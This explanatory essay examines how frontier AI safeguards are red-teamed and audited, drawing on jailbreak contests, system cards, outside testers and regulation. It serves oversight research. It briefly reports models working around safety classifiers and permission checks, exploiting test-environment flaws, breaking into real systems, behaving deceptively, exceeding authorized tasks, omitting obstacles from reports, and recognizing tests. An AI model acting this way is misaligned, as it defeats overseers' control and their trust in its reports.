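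The people who test safeguards by attacking them range from employees to government researchers. Staff red teams usually have the most access. OpenAI's team can read the company's internal safeguard policies and a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it answers). Developers also hire specialist companies, which bring fresh ideas but may hope for repeat business. Prize programs, often called bug bounties, attract many more people and pay only for successful attacks. Government institutes and nonprofits are usually the most independent testers, but even they need the developer's cooperation, because only the developer can give them an unreleased model or switch off one safeguard to let them test another.

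### A prize that nobody won

Anthropic has published several rounds of results for a safeguard it calls Constitutional Classifiers. In the first version, one classifier screened users' prompts and another screened the model's answers. Both learned from artificial examples that Anthropic's model, Claude, helped write from a "constitution", a list of rules about what to allow. The rules allowed recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas.

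Anthropic was mainly worried about universal jailbreaks, single methods that work on many different harmful requests. Someone trying to make a chemical weapon would need answers to a series of questions, and a universal jailbreak would save them from finding a new method for each one.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first test, in which the company invited outsiders to attack a prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic gave them ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. Nobody got detailed answers to all ten questions with a single method.

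Some participants did extract harmful information, according to the accompanying research paper by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025). How much a few answers would help someone build a weapon depends on which questions were answered, so finding no universal jailbreak doesn't directly show how safe the system is.

Anthropic reported that the prototype also refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run. A classifier that blocked every request would have passed the same test. The result was good evidence that a very strict classifier could resist determined attackers, but Anthropic still had to show that a usable one could.

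Anthropic then built an improved version of the classifiers and attacked it with 10,000 automatically generated prompts. The share of prompts that got past Claude fell from 86% without the classifiers to 4.4% with them. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. They also increased the computation required by 23.7%.

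### A week of public attacks

From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The challenge had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, who had more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours in total.

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four participants, one of them a team of two, did so on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case. The other two got detailed answers to all eight questions, but with methods that Anthropic didn't consider universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000, including extra prizes for the two who hadn't met the original conditions.

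Participants in the public trial therefore found in a week what those in the prize program had not found in two months. They spent only about a quarter more hours, so effort alone is unlikely to explain the difference. They had fewer questions to answer and got instant feedback from an automated grader. They were also presumably attacking a less strict system, since Anthropic had by then reduced the number of harmless requests its classifiers refused.

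Anthropic reports 339 participants in total, but its chart also shows 339 people passing the first level. The total therefore seems to leave out people who tried the first level and failed. If so, the rate of passing every level among everyone who tried was lower than four in 339.

The grader made mistakes as well. It was a version of Claude that compared each answer with one from an unguarded model, and it refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic estimates that regrading would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of submissions. Because only four participants succeeded, even a few wrong grades could change the main result, so Anthropic regraded the submissions of the two people who had passed seven levels but not the eighth.

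Anthropic points out two ways in which the trial was easier than a real attack. A real attacker has no grader and might have to try out the instructions to learn whether they work. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could investigate users who repeatedly trigger them and then update the classifiers. But the trial was harder in at least one way, since participants had only a week and real attackers have no deadline.

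### The successor's clean record

In further testing, Anthropic found that the first system was still vulnerable to two broad kinds of attack. Some of these attacks also made the model less capable, which would make its harmful advice less reliable. Its score on a test of advanced science questions fell from 74% to as low as 32%. But the size of the drop varied, and Anthropic expects that attackers could find methods that preserve more of the model's ability.

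Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a two-stage replacement. The first stage uses little computation and checks every conversation for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity. If it finds any, it passes the exchange to a more powerful system, which examines the question and the answer together. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because it only passes exchanges on and doesn't refuse any itself. The whole system adds about 1% to the computation required.

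| Test | System attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize program | Prototype, too strict for normal use | 183 people, at least 3,000 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| Automated test | Improved version | 10,000 prompts | 4.4% succeeded, compared with 86% without classifiers |
| Public trial, 2025 | Guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 339 people, about 3,700 hours | One universal jailbreak and one borderline case |
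| Successor's test | Two-stage system | Over 1,700 hours, 198,000 attempts | One high-risk vulnerability, no universal jailbreak |

The research paper *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) defines the clean result more precisely. No attack got answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an undefended model's. As in the first test, an attack that got such answers to only seven would not count.

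The successor's testers also spent only 1,700 hours, less than half the roughly 3,700 hours in which participants in the public trial found one clear universal jailbreak. At that average rate, testers would find none in 1,700 hours about 63% of the time, even if the new system were no better than the old one. Testers differ in skill, so this estimate is rough, but it means that finding no universal jailbreak is weak evidence of improvement. Anthropic has stronger evidence for one part of the design, a classifier that can see both sides of a conversation. Human testers' success rate fell by more than half when they attacked it.

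Anthropic also reports the one high-risk vulnerability as a rate of 0.005 per thousand queries, the lowest of any method it has evaluated. The rate is useful for comparing systems that testers attacked in the same way, but it is a poor guide to the risk from a real attacker, who could use a vulnerability repeatedly after finding it once.

The new system refused 0.05% of harmless requests during a month of real traffic, which Anthropic calls an 87% drop from the original system's rate. The size of that drop is uncertain because the original figure of 0.38% came from only 5,000 conversations and wasn't statistically distinguishable from zero. It also measured the increase in refusals on a different Claude model. The 0.05% rate is more informative by itself, since it means users can expect about one unnecessary refusal in 2,000 requests.

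In the same article, Anthropic writes that its "bug bounty program" for the first system found one universal jailbreak. In its 2025 account, the bounty program found none, and the jailbreak came from the public trial. The later wording is less flattering to the company, so it probably just merges the two tests. But someone who read only one account would get a different idea of which test found the jailbreak than someone who read only the other.

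### What the attackers could see

System cards cover many more risks than reports on a single safeguard, usually in less detail. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports both component tests, in which OpenAI attacked the model without the classifiers that protect it in normal use, and product tests, in which it attacked the model together with its safeguards. The difference matters as much here as it does for malware detectors.

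The attackers in the second set had more information than a real attacker would, which makes their failed attacks more reassuring. OpenAI's own testers could read the model's chain of thought and the rules that the safeguards enforce. Four private companies had what OpenAI calls "grey-box" access, which showed them the stage at which the system had blocked an attack.

Such access may make a successful attack hard to interpret. If a tester needed the model's private reasoning to find a jailbreak, readers would want to know how much longer an ordinary user would take to find it. OpenAI doesn't give that comparison in its account of the automated tests.

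The component tests also include a comparison that favors the new model. OpenAI used attacking models to write prompts designed to beat its earlier models, then tested both old and new models on those prompts. OpenAI acknowledges that the older models were therefore expected to score low. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training, to check whether the new model had merely learned to resist familiar attacks.

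OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If the prompts came from the same process, part of that gap reflects how OpenAI chose them. The 8.5% that Astra didn't refuse is more useful, although it measures only the model, and other safeguards might have caught some of those requests.

### How effort and failures appear in system cards

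OpenAI often measures automated testing in computing time. For GPT-5.6, it reported the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100, a type of AI chip, or about 80 years on a single chip. For GPT-6 Astra, it reported 200,000 hours, but for only "one measured portion" of the work. OpenAI also says its newer attacking models find more with the same computing time. The two figures therefore don't show whether Astra got more testing or less.

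Computing time also measures only the scale of a test, since a poor attack can run for 200,000 hours without finding anything. OpenAI writes that universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind, and that it aims to make them slow and expensive to find. The most direct evidence of success would be the number of hours a skilled person needs to find one, which Anthropic's public trial roughly provided.

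The search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. OpenAI says it added measures against these jailbreaks and continues to test those measures. It doesn't say how many jailbreaks it found, or how often they worked before and after the changes.

The four private companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. The criteria required a jailbreak to produce help that OpenAI's policies forbid while leaving the model good enough at the task to be useful. That is a reasonable definition, given how much some jailbreaks reduce a model's ability. But in its section on this work, OpenAI does not name the companies or report how many hours they worked or how many attacks partly succeeded. The hours matter because finding no jailbreak would be much more reassuring if four skilled teams had worked for a month than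 if they had worked for a day.

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 come from the same class of model but have different safeguards. Their system card gives Anthropic's qualitative judgment, after internal and external red-teaming, that breaking Fable 5's cyber safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". When those safeguards detect a cybersecurity task, the system passes it to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, so an attacker who is caught may still get an answer, but a weaker one.

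Whether a safeguard has failed depends on what its developer wants to block. Anthropic chose to block some legitimate uses of Fable 5, including penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system with its owner's permission. It says that the same actions can be harmful or harmless depending on who carries them out, and that it needs better ways to identify trustworthy users. Anthropic would therefore say the safeguard had worked when it blocked a penetration tester, even though the tester would call the block a false alarm.

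Developers and outsiders can also disagree about whether an attack succeeded. SecurityWeek reports that soon after Fable 5's release, Anthropic disputed a claim that someone had jailbroken it. A developer can honestly report no failures while an outsider honestly reports one, if they define failure differently. Such disputes are easier to judge when the developer publishes its definition before the test, as Anthropic did in the contest guidelines for its public trial.

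Safeguards also change after release. Anthropic acknowledged at launch that Fable 5's safeguards were stricter than it would have liked. Two months later, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Most of those requests were presumably harmless, but the pre-release tests covered the stricter version, so they can't show how well the updated safeguards resist attack.

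In a later system card, Anthropic reports that monitoring its own staff's use of Claude Mythos 5.1 turned up rare cases in which the model itself worked around a safety classifier or a faulty permission check to finish a task. These cases, plus some in which the model started helper programs without permission checks, made up less than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. An outside partner also saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it wasn't meant to reach. A test that only checked whether users could trick the model would have missed both problems.

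When Google announced Gemini 3 in November 2025, it named the UK AI Security Institute and the companies Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode among its outside testers, but the announcement didn't include their results. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google reported that its newer model didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage. This result is evidence about the model's own conduct, but it doesn't show how well the safeguards would resist a malicious user.

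### When outsiders use their own questions

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested GPT-6 Astra on requests it had sorted into those a model should refuse and those it should answer. OpenAI published SecureBio's results alongside its own in the model's system card. In OpenAI's tests, the model responded safely to 99.8% of the most severe biology requests and 97% of requests with both harmful and legitimate uses. In SecureBio's tests, the model and its safeguards together refused 82.9% of the requests they should have refused.

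The gap doesn't prove that OpenAI's tests were too easy. SecureBio drew its own line between harmful and harmless requests, and OpenAI can count a response as safe even if it isn't a refusal. SecureBio has also noted that responses other than refusals can vary in risk. Still, the 82.9% result is a good reason not to treat 99.8% as a general success rate.

In SecureBio's test, Astra was clearly stricter than GPT-5.6 Sol, which had refused only 66.2% of the harmful requests. But the share of harmless requests refused also rose, from 1% to 4.7%. OpenAI's own biology test showed a smaller rise, from 1.1% to 2.2%, and the difference between the two results would matter to a biologist who uses the model every day.

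### A fault hidden behind another safeguard

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows what outside testers can find when a developer lets them test a model with some safeguards turned off. SecureBio got access to several versions of OpenAI's next model on October 26, 2026. In one version, OpenAI had disabled the biological classifiers, so only the model's own training could stop a harmful request.

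In one test, SecureBio asks a model to help evade the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Earlier OpenAI models had refused every request even without classifiers, but the new model refused only 2.1%. SecureBio reported this on October 30. A week later, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17.

From the start, the classifiers had blocked every request to the versions with full safeguards. Testing only the product would have missed the fault, and anyone who got around the classifiers would have found a model that would help. SecureBio gives this as a reason to keep both layers strong, and adds that developers may switch the classifiers off for trusted users.

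SecureBio retested the model after the fix, a step most of the security vendors don't report taking. But the new score of 100% came from the same test that had exposed the problem, so it is weaker evidence about other kinds of request. OpenAI could have fixed the general weakness or only this example of it.

OpenAI's own tests had also found problems. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discloses that the company saw the models' resistance to jailbreaks get worse and then changed when they refuse high-risk requests. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), credits OpenAI for reporting this plainly but considers the problem only partly solved. He also points to OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognizing when it was being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, both the developer's and outside testers' results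 will be too favorable.

### What the UK institute finds

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has tested safeguards from several developers. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), AISI reported finding universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, though some systems had become much harder to break. Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took about 10 minutes of expert time on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later.

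That measure fits OpenAI's stated aim better than computing time does, because it reflects the effort an attack takes. Seven hours is a large improvement over 10 minutes, but a determined person could easily spend that long. The institute's testers are specialists who may have more access than ordinary users, so an amateur would probably need longer. The institute also found that protection varied widely between models and between types of harmful request, so a good result for biology doesn't show that a model's cyber safeguards are equally strong.

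Outside testers have defeated safeguards that a developer had already tested, and with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the institute could not verify the final fix, according to The Decoder. Outsiders can confirm a fix only if the developer gives them the fixed version and enough time. SecureBio had both with GPT-6.2 Astra, though it delivered its final report only a week after receiving the updated versions.

A longer relationship can reduce this problem. OpenAI says the institute began attacking its biological safeguards in May 2025 under an arrangement that isn't tied to any one release. This lets testers retest a safeguard after it changes. They still depend on the company to continue the arrangement, since the institute has no legal power to demand access.

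Outside tests of a model also don't always test its safeguards. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) measured how well the models could break into a simulated company network with their cyber safeguards switched off. This shows how much damage the safeguards need to prevent. A company could mention AISI's involvement in its publicity without making clear that the safeguards were off during the test.

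The institute has also published advice on judging such evidence, *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems* (2025). It asks developers to take five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, including which attackers they must stop.
2. Describe the safeguards they plan to use.
3. Collect and document evidence that the safeguards are good enough.
4. Plan how to reassess them after release.
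5. Explain why the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

The first step would resolve many ambiguities in the system cards. "No universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours" would be easier to judge if the developer had said beforehand, for example, that its safeguards must withstand a skilled person for 1,000 hours. The fourth step applies to Fable 5's biology safeguards, which Anthropic relaxed two months after launch.

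### The model OpenAI didn't release

A developer's own tests can lead it to hold back a model. On September 28, 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorized.

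OpenAI's decision to give up this product is stronger evidence of serious testing than a system card full of good results. It could have sold the product while its rivals were releasing new models, and it had no fix to advertise at the same time. It may have gained some reputation for caution, but that seems a poor substitute for a flagship release.

The decision shows that a bad result can stop a release at OpenAI, but not how bad the result has to be. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI said stricter requirements were slowing its releases. By then it had released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Mowshowitz's highlights from its system card, that model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Outsiders would need the shelved model's results, and the standard it failed to meet,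 to judge how much had changed in the weeks between.

### Which rules require an outside test?

Developers currently choose many of their own outside testers and decide how much access to give them. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. The agreement implements voluntary commitments they made to the White House in September.

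An auditor may test a safeguard by attacking it, or may only check whether the company followed its own procedures. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors. How much the commitment adds will depend on those standards and on whether the auditors can publish what they find. If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditors will face the same pressure to please their clients as commercial test laboratories do.

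The European Union comes closest to requiring independent tests. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing, but they may do this themselves. Developers can also sign the EU's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply with the Act. The code requires them to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for the most serious risks, in addition to their own tests.

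The code lets a developer skip the outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searches early for qualified evaluators and can't find any. The first exception saves effort on minor updates but depends on a judgment that two models are similarly safe. That judgment is risky, because the test that exposed the fault in GPT-6.2 Astra was one in which its predecessor had refused every request. The second exception could matter a great deal in a field with few qualified testers.

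The code also asks signatories to give some independent evaluators free access to their models after release, and not to take legal action against those who follow the rules. This protection could be valuable, because security vendors have used license terms to stop researchers from naming their products. The code is weaker on publication, since signatories send their full reports to the EU's AI Office but have to publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

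California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require outside evaluation, so a developer could comply by reporting that it had done all the testing itself.

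Such a disclosure would still be useful, because customers and journalists could ask why no outsider had tested the model. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This prohibition should discourage a company from inventing a good result or hiding a bad one behind a misleading summary, but it does less to reveal a weakness that the company's own testers never found.

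## Which lessons carry over from security products to frontier AI safeguards?

An antivirus product and an AI safeguard both have to stop a few harmful inputs without blocking a much larger number of harmless ones, and both face people who change their approach when it fails. Four lessons from the security industry therefore seem to apply to AI developers, though each needs some adjustment. First, testing one classifier doesn't test the whole deployed system. Second, retraining on known attacks doesn't show resistance to new ones. Third, testers may prefer elaborate attacks to the simpler ones people use. Fourth, the company decides what to publish.

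### Classifiers that never ran

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on the platforms where paid contractors rate and test its models. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes the company's own account. Roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, and without logs nobody could review the traffic except by going back to the raw transcripts.

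Attacking the classifiers would not have revealed this, because the fault lay outside them. A product test through Claude's public app would have missed it too. Developers offer the same model through an app, a developer interface and internal platforms, and each may have different safeguards. A test of the whole system therefore covers only the route the testers used, which makes the lesson broader for AI than for antivirus software.

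In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call judging a whole system or company from one part an "abstraction error". They want outside auditors to examine the whole company, including how it uses models internally and how it makes safety decisions.

Component tests are still necessary. SecureBio found the fault in GPT-6.2 Astra only because OpenAI had switched the classifiers off. A company-wide audit also costs much more than an attack on one classifier, and it may provide less evidence of how well that classifier works.

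### Attacks the developer hasn't seen

Li and colleagues' malware detectors learned to resist one attack and stayed open to another. OpenAI's repair of GPT-6.2 Astra leaves a similar doubt.

AI safeguards may do better than security products. Packing can hide a program's real code from a static detector, but someone who wants instructions for a weapon must eventually get a usable answer. A classifier that checks answers can look for those instructions however the person phrased the request. This may be why Anthropic's testers had less success against a classifier that checked both sides of the conversation. But attackers can also try to disguise the answer, and two broad kinds of attack still worked on Anthropic's first system.

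OpenAI applied part of the lesson when it kept one automated attacker out of GPT-6 Astra's training. A secret test written by someone outside the company would be stronger. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a US government program that evaluates AI models on blind datasets. Safeguard tests could use the same approach if the testers also write new attacks once the old ones become known.

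Results may also go out of date faster than they used to. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a suspected Russian espionage group that used AI agents to test its malware against security products and rebuild any that was detected until it went undetected. Anthropic warns that capable attackers could, at least in theory, get around new detections faster than defenders can deploy them.

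### The cheapest way in

People who want harmful help from a model may not need a sophisticated jailbreak. According to Constantin, Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the vendors that supplied its contractors. A red-teaming role would have given the attacker access to a model without the biological classifiers. Using more computing time to write jailbreak prompts would not have uncovered that route.

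Anthropic's threat report describes other attackers who stole keys to AI services from companies they had broken into, and used one of the keys for about three weeks. Nearly all the misuse in the report involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The only misuse Anthropic found on its Fable or Mythos models was one case of illicit distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers.

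The stricter safeguards on those models may have worked, attackers may have chosen models that were easier to misuse, or Anthropic may have failed to notice attackers misusing the stricter ones. If attackers are choosing the easier models, a test of the newest one won't cover what they do. The report can't show how common any of these methods is, because Anthropic selected the "most notable and novel" cases and says they aren't typical.

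The bias toward elaborate attacks is probably weaker in AI testing than in malware research, because people who attack chatbots for prizes can use ordinary language and have a reason to look for the easiest method. For the gravest harms, one skilled, patient and well-funded attacker may also matter more than thousands of casual ones, so a developer has good reason to test its biological safeguards against attacks that require this much effort and money, even if hardly anyone uses them.

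### Who decides what the public learns

AI developers usually give outside assessors private information under individual contracts, and the public seldom sees the terms. Brundage and colleagues write that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of their assessments. Security vendors have much the same power over the tests they commission.

Some AI developers have arguably used that power better. Anthropic's account of the contractor traffic was embarrassing, and the company seems to have gained nothing from it except a reputation for candor. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), credits the company with revealing alarming things it didn't have to disclose. But his favorable view presumes that it is not "silently omitting the worst of it", which outsiders can't check. The public also learned of the gap only in August, about four months after it ended.

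METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has shown how an outside reviewer can make a company's influence on a review visible. It reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and published two versions of its review. The original covers the report as METR received it, and the update covers changes METR expected Anthropic to make. An appendix explains the differences, so readers can see what METR thought of the earlier text. The review concerned the risks of automating AI research, but red teams that test safeguards could do the same.

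### The dispute over election answers

NSS Labs eventually admitted that it had tested CrowdStrike's product with the wrong settings. A similar argument broke out over chatbots before the November 2026 US midterm elections.

Gardner (2026) announced the results of a test of seven AI services in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. Her nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, commissioned the test from Dewey Digital, which took its questions from popular Google searches. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Claude was wrong or out of date in one in three answers, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten.

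Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, as NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026). The nonprofit said it had found similar results on the web interface.

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) explains that Claude.ai shows people who ask about voting a banner linking to a nonpartisan source of voting information. The website also gives Claude standing instructions on political neutrality. Software that calls the model directly may have neither the banner nor the instructions.

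But neither a banner above an answer nor an instruction to be neutral corrects a wrong date in that answer. Both sides could therefore be right. Claude may have made the same mistakes on the website, where a careful voter could have followed a link to the correct information. Separate error rates for each interface, with a note of whether web search was on, would settle most of the dispute. Gardner's announcement includes neither this information nor the size of the October sample. Gardner promised the full methodology in a final report in November.

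Anthropic's own figures look much better, but they don't measure whether its models give voters accurate facts. In April, Anthropic reported that two of its models responded appropriately to 100% and 99.8% of 600 election prompts. An appropriate response meant refusing the harmful half, such as requests for election misinformation, and helping with the legitimate half. In a separate test, the models searched the web in response to 92% and 95% of questions about the midterms. A search makes an up-to-date answer more likely, but the model can still get it wrong.

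Testers faced the same choice of interface in 2024, when about 50 experts tried election questions on five AI models. The organizers acknowledged in the *Las Vegas Sun* that the developer interfaces they used don't always give the same answers as the chatbots' websites, but pointed out that many other services depend on those interfaces. That justifies testing them, as long as nobody presents the results as findings about the websites.

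### What a hosted developer can see

Skylight could study Cylance's antivirus product in private for as long as it liked. A hosted AI model runs on computers the developer controls or rents, so the developer can usually record every query, spot repeated attempts, ban the account and strengthen the safeguard. A calculation based on an attacker making 200 attempts without consequences may therefore exaggerate the danger.

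Hosting also lets a developer estimate how often people misuse its product. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzed 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51% of US conversations concerned elections or voting, and about 0.002% contained requests that broke the company's election rules. An antivirus vendor would find misuse much harder to measure this way, because its product may leave no record of the malware it misses.

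The 0.002% figure is still a rough estimate. If it refers to the whole sample, it represents about five conversations, and the true rate could plausibly be a third of that or more than double. It also includes only violations that Anthropic's analysis recognized. Use then changed quickly. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day more than 5% of US conversations on Claude.ai were specifically about elections or voting, about ten times the earlier share. The company concluded that misuse "remained rare", but outsiders can't check this because they don't have the conversations.

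A developer also loses this advantage when it stops looking, as Anthropic did with the contractor traffic. Bans work less well against someone who uses a stolen key, since the account belongs to a real customer, or who spreads attempts over many accounts.

Developers lose the advantage when they release a model's weights openly. Anyone can then download the model, practice attacks on it in private and retrain it to stop refusing. The developer is worse off than an antivirus vendor, which can send its customers an update, because attackers can keep using the old version of the model.

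### Harm that is hard to count

Malware tests have a fairly clear outcome. The altered file either works or fails, and another laboratory can usually repeat the test on the same file. Harmful advice is harder to judge. An answer may contain nine steps of a dangerous procedure and omit the tenth, and how much it helps depends on what the reader already knows. Testers also can't safely publish the worst answers for others to check.

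Constantin reports that Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 examine every message that people had sent in the contractor traffic during the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from deliberate red-teaming, which left 62. That is reassuringly few among 133 million exchanges, but the count depends on the model's judgment, and the model could have missed dangerous conversations or flagged harmless ones.

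The contrast with malware is easy to overstate. Analysts can at least run a program to see what it does, but they sometimes disagree about whether it is malicious or whether an altered version still works.

### When an average misleads

A safeguard can look better than another in a table of failure rates and still allow more harm. Suppose one safeguard lets through 1% of harmful requests and each failure does one unit of harm. Another lets through only 0.01%, but each failure does 10,000 units. Over 10,000 harmful requests, the first will fail about 100 times and allow about 100 units of harm. The second will fail about once but allow about 10,000 units, which is 100 times as much harm.

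Averages are least useful for weapons that could kill many people. They are more useful for wrong voting dates, since the damage grows with the number of voters who read them. Security products have rare disasters too, as when a single piece of ransomware stops a hospital from working. A developer could report a rate for minor, frequent harms, but for the gravest harms it would be more informative to report how close anyone came to a complete answer and how long that took.

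### Testing by permission

Anyone can open an account with a public chatbot, but attacking it may violate the developer's terms. According to a policy brief from Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, leading companies' terms prohibit outside safety research, which exposes researchers to bans or legal action. Security vendors' licenses create similar problems, but AI testers also depend on the developer for access to unreleased models.

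The developer can withdraw that access. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during evaluations. The models were running without cyber safeguards, and an outside tester's environment had been connected to the internet by mistake. Five days later, the UK AI Security Institute reported an incident in its own testing. Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). By the end of August, it had resumed them under new conditions. Testers must normally use a sealed environment with no internet access, tell the model what is off limits and monitor it in real time.

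These incidents are the strongest argument for letting developers control access, because testing a dangerous model can harm uninvolved people. The precautions seem sensible, but the company under test wrote them and decided when testing could restart. A small research group may also struggle to afford continuous monitoring. An independent body could set similar rules without giving developers the power to stop an unwelcome test.

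### Protecting testers and paying auditors

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposed that AI companies voluntarily commit not to sue researchers who act in good faith or close their accounts. It argued that companies shouldn't be the only judges of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic were under their policies at the time.

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounty programs for other companies, announced a standard safe harbor, a legal promise that AI developers could adopt. CyberScoop reports that it builds on a US Justice Department policy protecting good-faith security research. According to HackerOne's documentation, a safe harbor rules out legal action only by the organization that adopts it, so a researcher could still face a claim from someone else. Adoption is also voluntary, and a company that fears embarrassing results has little reason to adopt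 it. Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create safe harbors as well, but only for testers who follow established good practice.

They mainly propose using auditors with access to confidential information. They define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception, but the top two levels aren't yet feasible. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties and wait before moving to a job at a company they had audited, and a separate body would oversee them. Some of the paper's authors work for organizations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and could gain from more demand for audits, though the proposal would also subject such organizations to stricter rules.

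Funding for outside assessments is harder to arrange. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund. An auditor would then depend less on any one client, though the industry as a whole could still cut the budget. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, is more cautious and recommends outside assessments "where appropriate", as a complement to internal ones. Testers also have limited money, staff and time, according to a discussion published by the UK AI Security Institute, so even willing ones have to choose what to leave out.

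The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of nine countries and the European Union, has also issued a best-practice document for outside evaluators. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends as much transparency as possible by default. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the Canadian proposal would still let evaluators withhold weapons-related datasets and details of jailbreaks. These exceptions answer the main objection about secrecy, because a reader can judge a test without learning how to repeat the attack.

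### What a published test would have to state

A developer could publish everything in this table without giving attackers a usable method. It might withhold some details until it had fixed a fault.

| What to state | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| The model version, the interface, and which safeguards and tools were on | Claude's election answers may have come with different safeguards on the website and the developer interface |
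| What the attackers could see and change | A failed attack is more reassuring if the attackers could read the model's private reasoning |
| The number of people, hours and attempts, and what counted as one attempt | "No universal jailbreak" means little after a day's work and much more after a year's |
| Every failure, including partial ones, under a definition set before the test, and the share of harmless requests refused | A developer can turn a failure into a success by changing the definition, or avoid failures by refusing almost everything |
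| Who chose the tests and who paid for them | A developer may choose attacks that its safeguard already resists |
| Who could delay, edit or block publication, and whether anyone did | One good result may be the only one of five that the company released |
| What changed afterward, and whether testers tried both the old attack and new ones | A repair may stop only the attack that exposed the fault |

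Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind their conclusions and withdraw the conclusions when those assumptions no longer hold. Safeguard testers could likewise list the changes that would require a new test, such as Anthropic's relaxation of Fable 5's biology safeguards.
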